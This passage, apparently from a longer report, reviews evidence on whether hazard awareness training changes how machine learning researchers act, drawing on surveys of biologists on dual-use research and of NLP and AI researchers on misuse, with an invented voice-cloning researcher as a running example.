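# Does hazard awareness training change how machine learning researchers behave?

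## Decide which behaviour the training should change

Hazard awareness training is any course, briefing or structured conversation meant to help researchers recognise and act on ways their work could be misused or cause harm. Machine learning researchers build computer systems that learn from data, and their work may be a trained model, a dataset, code or a published method.

Nobody has convincingly shown that hazard awareness training changes how machine learning researchers behave. Ethics courses for scientists fairly reliably raise test scores, but there is little evidence that they change conduct, and even less for machine learning researchers. *Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching* (Crean, Gordijn and Kearns, 2024) reviewed 86 publications and concluded that teaching can improve awareness and reasoning, but that motivation and action are harder to change. *Interventions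 to prevent misconduct and promote integrity in research and publication* (Marusic, Wager and colleagues, 2016), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, rated the evidence on misconduct itself as very low in quality.

Most of this evidence comes from courses in the responsible conduct of research, which cover data handling, authorship, misconduct and the protection of research participants. A researcher can follow every rule in such a course and still publish something dangerous. Anyone commissioning hazard awareness training therefore has to decide early which kind of harm it should address and what researchers should do differently afterwards.

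A course that teaches "harm" in general leaves participants unsure which kinds to look for. Voice cloning, in which software learns to imitate a particular person's speech from a recording, can lead to several. Research on it is dual-use because it serves good ends, such as letting patients who are losing their speech keep their own voice, but others can use the results to cause harm. Deliberate harm is misuse. *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (Barnett, 2023) uses an older definition of malicious use that covers any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*, reported a clear case in which scammers impersonated a specific sheriff. An accident is harm that nobody intends, such as when a synthetic voice reading out a prescription garbles the dose. Wider social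 harm can arise even when the software works and its users mean well, for example when voice actors lose work or people stop trusting telephone calls. Restricting who can download the model may slow the scammers, but it will not correct the garbled dose, and it may do nothing for the actors.

### Four steps from noticing to acting

In 1983, the psychologist James Rest proposed that moral behaviour has four parts: a person recognises a moral issue, judges what would be right, forms an intention to do it, and acts. Educators have used this model for decades to design courses, and it is useful for finding which parts a course doesn't reach.

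Mara, an invented researcher, works in a university speech group. Her new model copies a voice from ten seconds of audio. A conference has accepted her paper on it, and on Friday she plans to post the code and the weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) for anyone to download.

Mara may never recognise a moral issue, because she thinks of the model as a tool for dubbing films and every group she knows posts its weights. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) describes several ways awareness fails. A situation may be ambiguous, an action may be so customary that nobody thinks about it further, or people may see the consequence but place the responsibility elsewhere, as Mara would if she thought of fraud as a matter for the police. Recognition is also partly a skill. According to *Assessing Ethical Skills*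 (2021), a guide to testing each of Rest's components, experts read a moral situation faster and more accurately and work out what role they might play in it.

Some evidence suggests that Mara's field has been weak here. Barnett read 171 research papers on models that generate audio, from February 2018 to February 2023, and found that 16 (9%) discussed any possible negative impact, while 65% mentioned positive ones. These figures only cover what researchers published, and some may have noticed a hazard and left it out. The papers also all predate the voice fraud of the past few years.

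If she does see the risk of fraud, she has to weigh it against the value of letting other scientists check her results and against the needs of patients. Careful people could disagree about this, so a decision to release doesn't prove bad judgement. Her judgement is at fault if she assumes, without checking, that equally good cloning tools are already free to download. Her general values won't determine her decision either. Van den Berg and colleagues give the example of a civil servant who values fairness over loyalty and would refuse a friend a permit, but wouldn't toss a coin to decide whether to save that friend or a stranger from drowning. In the studies they surveyed, general moral values explained at best about 4–9% of the variation in behaviour.

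Mara may conclude that she should hold the weights back, but a doctoral student in the group needs the release for a job application and a rival laboratory is close behind. She still believes she should withhold the weights, but she does not form the intention to do it. The same gap between judgement and intention appears in simpler settings. According to *Bridging the Divide*, a study of academic dishonesty, many students cheat even when they believe cheating is wrong. The gap is also hard to address in a classroom. *Educating for Responsible Research Practice in Biomedical Sciences* points out that students without real experience struggle to understand how funding, publication counts and media coverage might influence them.

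Or Mara intends to wait, but the weights go up on Friday anyway because she doesn't know who could approve a delay and the head of the group has already announced the date. Pappas and Berne (2026), in *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development*, argue that people stay silent at work more often because they have weighed the risks of speaking than because they lack courage. In their account, junior engineers usually know what they should say but not how to say it without putting themselves in jeopardy. At this point, a named person to call and some practice in making the call might help Mara, but more lessons on the dangers of voice cloning would not.

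Critics of Rest's scheme doubt that people reason in this order. On the intuitionist view, people feel a moral judgement first and then reason to justify it. Van den Berg and colleagues reply that the four steps allow for intuition as well as deliberation, because they describe only the minimum that must happen before a value affects behaviour. That minimum is enough for designing a course. Pappas and Berne point out that competence in one step does not guarantee competence in another, so teaching awareness and reasoning will not by itself produce motivation and action.

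### Behaviours an evaluator can observe

"Being more responsible" is not something anyone can count. Serious harm is countable but rare, and it may surface years later in another country, so a programme that waited for it would learn nothing. The useful targets lie in between. They are decisions that researchers make fairly often and that leave a trace:

- asking for a review, by sending a plan or a finished model to a colleague, an ethics board or a security team while there is still time to change it;
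- changing an experiment or dropping it, for example by leaving out a test of how well the model imitates public figures;
- staging a release, which might mean publishing the paper first, giving the weights to a few vetted groups, and opening access later or never;
- adding a safeguard, such as an inaudible mark in the generated speech or a check that the speaker has consented;
- reporting a concern about one's own project or somebody else's;
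- moving to safety work, in other words taking a job or starting a project whose purpose is to reduce such harms.

Two of these behaviours appear in a real case close to Mara's. According to the project page for Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company released a model on 25 August 2025 that could synthesise up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. By 5 September it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose, and it removed the code. Anyone who had already downloaded a copy still had it, which is the argument for staging a release beforehand. For a later model, Microsoft (2025) supplied the voices only in an embedded format, to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked users who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. Microsoft gave misuse and deepfake risk as its reasons, so the case illustrates the behaviours but is not evidence for training.

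Some behaviours suit an evaluation better than others. Moves to safety work are rare and slow, and a difference between trained and untrained researchers may be a selection effect, since someone who volunteers for a course on AI hazards may already have been planning the move. Dropped experiments are hard to find because few people record what they chose not to do, and dropping a harmless one is a loss. Impact statements, the passages in papers or proposals that describe the work's possible effects on society, are easy to count, but an author can write one at the last minute and change nothing else. For most programmes, asking for a review before release is probably the best first choice. It happens often enough to measure, leaves a dated record, and is something a junior researcher has the authority to do. It also allows the reviewer to conclude that nothing is wrong.

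By late 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) write most of the code at the leading laboratories. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. It also reports the team's view that nobody has a complete mental picture of the codebase. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

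This leaves most of the list above unchanged, because most of those behaviours don't involve writing code. People still decide whether to release a model and to whom, whether to ask for a review, whether to report a concern and where to work. Changing an experiment and adding a safeguard are now shared tasks, in which a person sets the goal and accepts the result, and an agent may make much of the choice about how to get there. A researcher who has not read the code will not notice a hazard in it. Exercises in reading code line by line therefore prepare people for work that fewer of them do. It makes more sense to practise the decisions people still make, mainly when they write instructions for the agent and when they approve its work.

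### What a study measured

Studies of training use the word "effective" for very different results. The outcome level is what a study measured, from participants' opinion of the course up to their observed conduct. Marusic and colleagues sorted outcomes with a scale that the training researcher Donald Kirkpatrick devised and others later refined. The examples from Mara's group are invented.

| Level | What the study measures | What it would look like in Mara's group |
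|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaction to the course | Mara rates the workshop five out of five |
| 2a | Attitudes and perceptions | She agrees more strongly that authors should think about fraud |
| 2b | Knowledge and skills | She finds the hazards in a written case and defends a decision about it |
| 3a | Intention | She says she will ask for a review before her next release |
| 3b | Actual change in practice | The review board receives her request before the weights go online |
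| 4 | Change in the organisation | The department requires a review of every voice model |

Level 2b covers recalling rules, recognising a problem and judging it. A study at that level may have tested any of these, and you can only tell which by looking at the test.

Marusic and colleagues treated reaction as a secondary outcome because it is the easiest to collect and the least informative. Attitudes are more useful to measure. The review justified including them with the theory of planned behaviour, in which attitudes help to predict intentions, along with what people believe others expect of them and how much control they think they have. If a lecture improves Mara's attitude but her group's expectations and her own lack of control stay the same, her intention may not change.

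The setting also changes between using a skill in the classroom and using it at work. Students given a written case know there is something to find, but Mara has no such cue on an ordinary Friday. In *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training*, van den Hoven, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) distinguish learning, which is shown in the classroom, from behaviour, which is shown outside it, and they found that evaluators rarely look outside the classroom. Their own examples blur this distinction a little. One of the European programmes they describe lists comparing and prioritising ways of managing data as a behaviour, yet a student could do that during the lesson.

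In the review by Crean and colleagues, 36 publications claimed that teaching improves awareness and 2 claimed that it cannot. For action, the count was 13 to 8. These are counts of claims, not of successful courses, and much of the support for the claims about action rests on self-report, meaning what people say they did or would do. Thirty-one publications mentioned unvalidated surveys as a way to assess courses, and three mentioned observation. Self-report can be unreliable. In one survey cited by Crean and colleagues, 93% of participants believed they were honest and trustworthy, but 73% of the same people admitted that they had recently lied or cheated.

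A stronger intention to act does not show that behaviour has changed, though it is especially tempting to settle for one. Pappas and Berne tested 84 engineering undergraduates before and after a course that included practice in speaking up. Scores rose on all four measures, including intention and performance in written or acted scenarios. They describe these as indicators of ethical action, not as behaviour in professional settings.

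Researchers' behaviour can also change without their learning anything. Marusic and colleagues found that the design of a journal's form affected how truthfully authors reported their contributions. Similarly, a rise in review requests after a course may be due to a new button on the upload page, so an evaluator needs to know what else changed that month.

### How to read an effect size

Researchers use different tests with different scales, so they convert results into an effect size. The common one, d, expresses the difference between trained and untrained people in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

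d = (average of trained group − average of untrained group) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread of scores in the two groups. If untrained researchers average 60 points on a test, trained ones average 64.8, and the standard deviation is 10, then d = 4.8 ÷ 10 = 0.48. Some studies instead compare the same people's scores before and after a course, so their d also includes any gain from taking the test twice. A similar measure, g, corrects d for small samples by multiplying it by about 1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9), where N is the total number of people. With 20 people, a d of 0.48 becomes a g of 0.46.

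If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with equal spread, the average trained person scores above about 68% of untrained people at d = 0.48, and above about 60% at d = 0.25. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Researchers who pool many studies also look for moderators, which are features of a course or study, such as its length or the kind of test, that go with larger or smaller effects.

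An effect size applies only to the outcome that was measured. Pappas and Berne estimate that moral judgement explains roughly 10 to 15% of the variation in observed moral behaviour, a correlation of 0.32 to 0.39. Even if the whole correlation reflected judgement causing behaviour, a course that raised judgement by 0.48 standard deviations would improve behaviour by about 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations (0.48 × 0.32 to 0.48 × 0.39). The average trained person would then behave better than about 56 to 58% of untrained people.

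## Measure awareness first, as surveys of life scientists did

To show that training made researchers think more about misuse, we need to know how much they thought about it beforehand. Biologists have the longest record of measuring this, largely because of the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. At review conferences in 1986, 1991 and 1996, its member states called for the education of scientists. The idea of a code of conduct is older, and Rappert and Dando trace it to 1968 in *Challenges in Proposing a Code of Conduct with Dual-Use Perspectives*.

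Interest in what individual researchers thought came later. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, describes how attention widened after 2001 from who could obtain dangerous germs to include what scientists published. Early that year, Australian researchers reported on a mousepox virus they had altered while trying to make a contraceptive for pest mice. The virus killed even immunised animals. That autumn, somebody posted anthrax spores to American media offices and the Senate, and in 2002 another group announced that it had made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Governments and scientific academies began to ask whether ordinary biologists saw such risks as their concern. At a treaty meeting in 2005, Australia reported a low level of awareness among its own scientists.

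Different ways of measuring awareness show different things. A questionnaire with fixed answers shows how common each answer is, if enough people reply and remember their own habits correctly. A discussion reveals scientists' reasons and lets them object to the question, but the views of a few talkative people can be mistaken for those of the whole group. Participants also learn from the discussion, so they cannot serve as an untrained baseline afterwards. Counting the papers or grant applications that reviewers flagged does not rely on memory, but a low count may mean either that there were few hazards or that few people noticed them.

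### Most scientists fell short of their own standard

In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) let scientists set the standard for how much awareness is enough, which surveys of awareness usually leave open. In early 2022 they emailed 347 people in life science departments at one prestigious US research university, and 183 replied (53%). They discarded 56 replies from people who had rushed or failed an attention check, leaving 127 researchers who directly manipulate DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. Most were postdoctoral researchers or graduate students, and 27 were faculty. Few worked with very dangerous germs, with only four in laboratories at the second-highest safety level and none at the highest.

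Greene and colleagues randomly split the participants into four branches to keep the questionnaire short. One branch covered laboratory accidents, another covered deliberate misuse of biological material from the laboratory, and another covered information release, meaning sharing results that others then misuse. Information release is the closest of these to posting a voice model's code and weights. The remaining 22 people answered different questions.

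In the three main branches, participants reported how often they considered the risk in their own laboratory, on a scale from "never or almost never" to "daily", and how often a typical scientist in their research community should consider it. Participants met their own standard if they reported considering the risk at least as often as they said a typical scientist should.

| | Laboratory accidents | Deliberate misuse | Information release |
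|---|---|---|---|
| People in the branch | 35 | 37 | 33 |
| Non-faculty who met their own standard | 4 of 19 | 1 of 24 | 4 of 22 |
| Faculty who met their own standard | 3 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| Had formal training on this risk | 70% | 13% | 7% |
| Agreed, at least slightly, that considering it was unofficially their responsibility | 71% | 82% | 93% |

Across the three risks, 17 of the 84 people who answered both questions (about one in five) met their own standard. Nearly everyone thought a typical researcher should consider each risk at least once a year, but many participants did so less often. When asked about deliberate misuse and about information release, non-faculty most often answered that they had never or almost never considered the risk. Most groups never or almost never discussed either risk at laboratory meetings.

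The branches are too small for finer comparisons. Even if the 24 non-faculty in the misuse branch were a random sample, the true share meeting their own standard could be as high as about 21%. Greene and colleagues conclude that participants met their expectations more often for accidents than for the other two risks, but their counts support only the comparison with misuse. Among faculty and non-faculty combined, 7 of 25 met their expectations for accidents, 2 of 31 for misuse and 8 of 28 for information release.

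The answers are also self-reported and come from one university. Greene and colleagues think the people who ignored the invitation were probably less interested in the subject, in which case actual awareness is lower. The shortfall may be partly reasonable, because someone who works with harmless bacteria might sensibly think about misuse less often than a typical colleague should. Of 91 people asked how much harm their laboratory could do if it were careless, 71 answered none or a small amount. But most participants had received no teaching that would help them judge the potential for misuse. Of the 17 people in the fourth branch who said which targets of harm they had ever considered, most had thought of the public, but far fewer had thought of crops, farm animals or physical materials.

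Participants had the least training on information release, yet 93% of those asked about it accepted an unofficial responsibility to consider it. A course lecture telling them that they ought to care would mostly repeat what they already believe. Faculty also strongly agreed that considering the risks was officially part of their job, but junior participants had mixed views.

Most participants thought career pressures discouraged scientists from considering the risks, and only seven thought the pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of them. Participants also expected dealing with information release to become more burdensome as a project went on. Their average rating on a five-point scale rose from 2.39 at the design stage to 2.64 during data collection and 3.29 during writing and publication. A researcher like Mara, who first thinks about fraud after a conference has accepted her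 paper, would be dealing with it at the stage participants rated most burdensome.

### Some scientists had already changed their work

Scientists can think about a risk without acting on it. A much larger American survey, described in the National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009), also asked about action. The council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science sent it to the association's members in 2007. Of the 1,744 people who answered the question, 260 (15%) said that concern about dual-use research had led them to act, although no government rule required it. Some had dropped projects, ended collaborations or withheld results. Many had acted while designing the research or choosing collaborators, well before publication.

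This finding is about conduct, level 3b on the scale of outcomes, although it rests on self-report. Some researchers say they change their work without being ordered to, but the finding cannot show whether a course influenced them. Some of the changes may not have been good. A few respondents described foreigners as security risks, and the committee in charge of the report worried that some scientists were overreacting by breaking off collaborations and keeping foreigners out of their laboratories. An evaluator who only counts changes after a course would score those as successes.

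The 15% is also a shaky estimate. According to the National Research Council's methods chapter, *Approach*, the association emailed 10,000 members. Of these, 1,954 started the questionnaire and 1,570 finished it, a response rate of about 16%. The association had cut the link between names and answers to protect anonymity, so nobody could check how respondents differed from nonrespondents. If none of the nonrespondents had changed anything, the share among all 10,000 would be below 3%.

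The topic seems to have attracted people who already knew about it. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with select agents, the germs and toxins that the US government restricts, but the committee calculated that fewer than 10% of the country's working life scientists could legally handle them at the time. Some of the gap may come, for example, from work done before registration became compulsory or from the use of toxins in small, exempt amounts. But people with this experience may also have been more likely to reply. The committee offered its results as hypotheses for later studies and declined to generalise from them.

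In the National Academies' *Results of the Survey*, another chapter of the same report, 82 researchers said their current work fell into one of seven categories of experiment that a government advisory board had singled out for special review. Thirty per cent of them did not consider that work dual-use. This result doesn't directly measure how well researchers recognise dual-use work, because the categories only select work for a closer look, and the board never assumed that everything in them would turn out to be dual-use. Some of these people may have looked closely and reached a defensible view. Anyone writing a test for a course on AI hazards will face the same difficulty, because a project can match a warning sign without being hazardous.

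In the National Research Council figures, 68% of respondents wanted lectures and materials on dual-use research for students and 55% wanted institutions to make training compulsory for scientists, but only 21% accepted restrictions on publishing findings because of their dual-use potential. Support for teaching is an attitude (level 2a), and perhaps an easy one to hold, since lectures burden scientists less than limits on what they may publish.

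### In discussion, some scientists knew of the risk and rejected it

From the mid-2000s Brian Rappert, a sociologist, and Malcolm Dando, a specialist in biological weapons control, held interactive seminars on the subject for life scientists. They began in the United Kingdom and within a few years had held some 90 seminars in 13 countries. They wanted to raise awareness and encourage deliberation, and they also learned what participants thought. They found that lack of awareness was widespread, and that working scientists' views differed from those of the specialists trying to strengthen the weapons treaty.

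Times Higher Education's *Science blasé on terror* reports some findings from Rappert's early focus groups. Many of the scientists saw little sign of a threat from biological weapons and did not think advances in their field added to it. One, horrified by the suggestion, objected that "you're damning technology just because it may be possible" to make the Ebola virus with it in a few years. Julia Higgins, then vice-president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, responded that the findings showed the need for training.

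Her conclusion doesn't follow for that scientist, who had understood the argument and disagreed with it. A questionnaire that recorded only "sees no threat" would not distinguish this scientist from someone who had never heard of the problem. The seminars made it possible to tell the two apart, which is their main advantage over a survey. They are weaker as evidence about training, because each one taught participants while measuring them, and because Rappert and Dando learned about participants' knowledge and attitudes, not what they did in the laboratory afterwards.

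Oeschger and Jenal (2018), in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, describe a smaller consultation that led its organisers to change their plans. The Swiss Academy of Sciences wanted to write a code of conduct on misuse, and it invited scientists to three structured discussions and a panel. Forty-six took part, 28 of them senior. Awareness varied by field. People who worked with dangerous infectious agents, and some in synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms with new functions), said they already considered misuse when designing experiments and often discussed it with colleagues. Participants from other fields rated awareness as low among their peers and students, and among the biosafety officers and managers a worried student might approach. Graduate students said their degrees had not covered misuse, even where they had covered research integrity and biosafety.

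Very few participants could point to any action. One had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse, and another had turned down an international collaboration because of the risk. Only one of the more than 30 institutes represented had specific guidelines. Most participants thought misuse very unlikely, because the anthrax letters were the only large incident they knew of and they believed a terrorist could find natural germs more easily than use the latest laboratory methods. Most still thought the subject deserved more discussion.

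A majority doubted that a code would be useful, and many disliked the restrictive tone of existing ones. Almost everyone preferred awareness-raising and open discussion, so the academy published a brochure instead. A few participants thought this would not go far enough, because competition for grants and jobs discourages scientists from bringing up the risks of their own work. They wanted funders to pay extra for projects that examined those risks. Four years later, most of Greene and colleagues' participants also described career pressures as a deterrent.

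The Swiss participants were a small, invited group, and their estimates of other people's awareness are second-hand. However, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) lists studies that also found little awareness among life scientists in the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia, Argentina, Israel, Kenya, Uganda and Ukraine. What counts as awareness may vary, though. Rappert cites interviews and laboratory observation in sub-Saharan Africa, where scientists regarded dual-use risks as hypothetical and often understood biosecurity as a problem of poor local waste disposal. A Western questionnaire might classify these scientists as unaware when they had put a more immediate danger first.

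### Reviewers hardly ever flagged anything

Rappert noticed that reviewers almost never caught the hazards that scientists overlooked. After the journals of the American Society for Microbiology adopted guidelines on dangerous papers in 2003, editors sent 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review. The Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none of them for that reason. Between 2009 and early 2014 the Wellcome Trust, a large British funder, flagged two grant applications for possible misuse and turned both down on scientific grounds. In 2012 the US National Institutes of Health counted 785 projects that used especially dangerous germs or toxins, and even of these, officials designated only 10 as dual-use research of concern.

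The simplest explanation is that very little research is dangerous enough to flag. Marris and colleagues give this some support by arguing that policymakers overlook tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by working alongside others and cannot get from a published method. A would-be attacker who lacks that skill gains less from a single paper than people who warn about such research usually assume.

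Another possibility is that the people involved don't recognise a hazard when they see one. Most review systems depend on researchers to identify concerns in their own work, and Rappert notes that many studies have found few researchers who are aware of such concerns. Editors may be no more aware. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life science journals by the bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written dual-use policy. One editor had reviewed dual-use papers without having heard the term, and another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

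Rappert argues that reviews flag little research largely because of how they work. Reviewers look at one experiment at a time, and since most experiments add only a little to earlier work, no single one stands out. Reviewers also tend to assume that research will bring benefits but expect somebody to demonstrate the risks, and they have no agreed method for weighing the two. On this account, even a perfectly informed reviewer would flag very little. The best-known exception is consistent with this account. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended leaving details out of two papers on making a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, but it reversed its decision the following March.

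There may also be less to flag because scientists deal with some problems before any formal review. The 260 people in the 2007 survey reported doing so. Rappert also describes a 2013 case in which researchers who found a new type of botulinum toxin with no effective treatment consulted several government agencies and published without the genetic sequence.

These explanations can all be partly true. Training should produce more flags if reviewers and authors fail to recognise hazards, but not if the procedure is at fault or there is little to find. Nobody seems to have trained one group of reviewers and compared its flags with those of an untrained group, so the low counts don't show that a course is needed. An organisation that trains its researchers to ask for a review should count the requests separately from the reviews that end in a warning, because the training could succeed in doubling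 requests even if warnings stayed at zero.

### Evaluations of teaching mostly stop at a test

In 2009, the National Research Council committee recommended examining whether existing dual-use education works. Lee, Chen and Marwaha (2023), in *The Need for Biosecurity Education in Biotechnology Curricula*, still judged current programmes lacking. They proposed 17 competencies for students but did not test a course that taught them.

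The US Department of Energy held seminars on dual-use research at its national laboratories in 2006. In an early evaluation, PNNL, one of those laboratories, used a short survey and three focus groups to find out how the seminars had worked and what scientists thought about security risks and possible controls. Such methods can measure reactions and attitudes (levels 1 and 2a) and, at best, collect people's own accounts of what they did later.

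Before-and-after tests measure level 2b, knowledge and skills. *Implementation and evaluation of a training program* covers annual refresher courses in biosafety and biosecurity for staff from 12 laboratories in Azerbaijan. In 2013, with 97 trainees, the median score rose from 30% before the course to 75% after it. In 2014, with 99 trainees, it rose from 57% to 82%. If many of the same people came back and the tests were equally hard, the drop from 75% to 57% between courses means they forgot part of what they had learned within a year. One trainee scored zero on a final test because it was in Azerbaijani, which he or she could not read, so scores don't always reflect knowledge of the subject.

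*Biosafety and Biosecurity Challenges Facing Veterinary Diagnostic Laboratories*, a study in Thailand, asked workshop participants the same questions before and after the workshop. Some questions asked them to define terms such as "biosafety" and "biosecurity" in their own words, and a facilitator marked the answers. Questions like these test recall, not whether someone would notice a problem in an experiment. Both courses dealt largely with the safe handling and security of germs, which is closer to laboratory safety than to deciding what to publish.

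A student competition offers evidence closer to whether people recognise risks in real projects. Teams in iGEM design projects with engineered organisms, and in 2021 the organisers introduced workshops on dual-use awareness. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* (Flores-Coronado, Alanis-Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 teams identified dual-use risks in their own projects that year. One had attended an iGEM workshop, three others had attended similar workshops run by local associations, and the remaining 11 had apparently attended neither. Judging the workshops' effect would also require knowing how many teams attended and identified no risk. Even then, keener teams may have been more likely to sign up.

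Recent surveys have not filled the gap. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports a survey of biosafety professionals in which 541 of the 1,096 people contacted in 2024 answered at least part of the questionnaire. The questions covered respondents' knowledge of US policy on dual-use research and how effective they thought it was, which are again levels 2a and 2b. The respondents advise on and review research, so their answers provide little evidence about the scientists who carry it out. No published evaluation of dual-use teaching appears to have checked whether biologists, once back in the laboratory, asked for more reviews, changed more experiments or withheld more results than untaught colleagues.

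### Low awareness does not prove that teaching will change conduct

Advocates of training usually cite the finding that few scientists had thought about misuse, and conclude that teaching them about it will change what they do. Sometimes they are right. Flores-Coronado and colleagues describe a team that built machine learning models for drug discovery and found that the models could also generate potential chemical weapons. "The thought had never struck us," the team wrote. The team then restricted access to details of the model and took other precautions. They had lacked only awareness of the risk, and already had the authority to act on it. This is a single case, however, and we know about it because the team chose to write about it.

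Greene and colleagues' survey found a problem beyond awareness. Participants accepted responsibility and said they ought to consider misuse more often than they did, but they saw career pressures discouraging this. Far more of them had training on accidents (about 70%) than on information release (7%), yet almost the same share met their own standard on each (28% and 29%). The accident training may still have had an effect, since participants considered accidents more often than the other risks, and training may have raised their standard along with their practice.

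Teaching may not raise awareness among scientists who have concluded, like many of the Swiss participants, that misuse is very unlikely. More facts about past weapons programmes may seem irrelevant to them. The tone of a course could matter here. Marris and colleagues criticise dual-use education for casting scientists as naive, and they cite interviews in which British scientists were far more willing to give time to biosecurity when treated as guardians than as dupes. This is evidence of stated willingness, level 3a at most, but treating scientists as guardians would take little effort.

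Smith, Martin and Novossiolova (2016), who support biosecurity education, call awareness essential but not sufficient in *Microorganisms*, and want it alongside other policies. Greene and colleagues recommend that courses explain exactly what to do about an unfamiliar risk and whom to call. They also suggest telling scientists that most of their colleagues feel responsible too, since people may stay quiet because they believe nobody else cares. Neither they nor anyone they cite had tested this among life scientists.

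A baseline survey can help an organisation decide which of these problems it has. Greene and colleagues came to think that "how often" was an imperfect question, because the right time to think about a risk depends on the work. They propose asking scientists to recall the last few times they planned a project or submitted a grant proposal, and to say in how many they considered what others might do with the results. A machine learning group could ask the same about releasing a model or dataset. People who never considered it can then say why. Those who had not heard of the risk may need a course, and those who judged it negligible may need better evidence, or may be right. People who thought they should have raised it but didn't are more likely to need a named contact, time in the schedule and the group leader's backing.

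## Measure awareness among machine learning researchers

Most machine learning researchers who answer surveys already think misuse matters, but fewer regularly think about it in their own work. In one small group, about a third took no precautions. Many also know little about the theory that AI safety researchers use. As with the biologists, persuading them to care is unlikely to be enough to change their behavior.

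Four surveys provide most of the evidence. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) and *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), which deals with human language. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI researchers more broadly.

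| Survey | When | Replies analysed | Share of the target group | Main question used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaffee and colleagues | April–June 2022 | 48 | Unknown (open invitation; 256 people started) | "What measures do you take to limit the potential misuse of your research" |
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | 327 | About 5% of 6,323 active authors | Whether building and releasing a system that can "easily be used in harmful ways" is unethical |
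| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | About 4% of 99,516 invited | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Field | Published January 2025 | 111 | About 10% of 1,090 invited | "How familiar are you with the following theoretical AI concepts?" |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. In all four surveys, the people who replied may differ from the large majority who didn't. Kaffee and colleagues think people interested in the topic of misuse were more likely to finish their questionnaire, so their figures probably overstate how careful the field is.

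### Many call misuse important, but fewer act on it

Kaffee and colleagues asked about dual use, which they described to participants as intentional use of a task for a harmful purpose besides its main one. Of the 48 people who finished, 77% said it was somewhat or very important to their research, but 46% said they thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to limit misuse, 31.8% said they did nothing. These answers are attitudes (level 2a) and self-reports of practice (level 3b). With so few people, the 31.8% figure could be off by about 13 percentage points either way, even if they were a random sample.

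The most common precaution, at 22.7%, was choosing topics that seemed hard to misuse. One participant preferred "niche tasks which (hopefully) can't be generalised such that they become harmful". This precaution is also the hardest to check, because it depends on the researcher's guess about what other people might do. Mara made such a guess when she thought of her voice model as a tool for dubbing films. Other participants wrote ethics statements, described the limits of their work or restricted access to it.

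The people who did nothing may still have known what could go wrong. Participants easily named harms that could come from their own tasks, including surveillance, fraud and the manipulation of public opinion. But many lacked support. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's help in preventing misuse, and 14% said they had no access to any. Most had an ethics board, but Kaffee and colleagues point out that ethical review usually deals with the people who take part in a study, and much less with effects on society. A board could approve the way Mara recorded her volunteers without asking about fraud.

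Researchers also disagree about whose job it is to prevent misuse. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 59% of those who took a side agreed that releasing an easily misused system is unethical. The figure was 74% among women and 53% among men. The statement does not define "easily", so some of the disagreement may come from respondents imagining different systems. Those who disagreed with the statement might still have favoured a staged release.

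Michael and colleagues also asked participants to predict how their peers would answer. On average they predicted 57% agreement, which was almost exactly right. One idea from the research on biologists is that scientists might speak up more if they knew how many colleagues also felt responsible, but language researchers as a group had little to learn about one another on this question. They underestimated how many of their peers think ethical considerations can conflict with scientific progress, predicting 59% on average when 74% agreed. A course could usefully tell people that most of their colleagues see this conflict too.

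A survey of 524 conference authors, published in 2021, found that most favoured reviewing research for possible harms before publication. That survey and the two from 2022 came before ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed since.

### Many researchers don't know the terms of AI safety

The concepts in Field's questionnaire mostly concern AI systems that might cause harm by pursuing goals nobody intended, whereas Kaffee and colleagues asked about people who misuse research. Field's participants rated their own familiarity with these concepts on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well".

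| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% | 21% |
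| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

This survey's abstract gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence, so people who quote the survey may get this figure wrong. In the results, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, and the other 16% who had heard of it knew a little about it.

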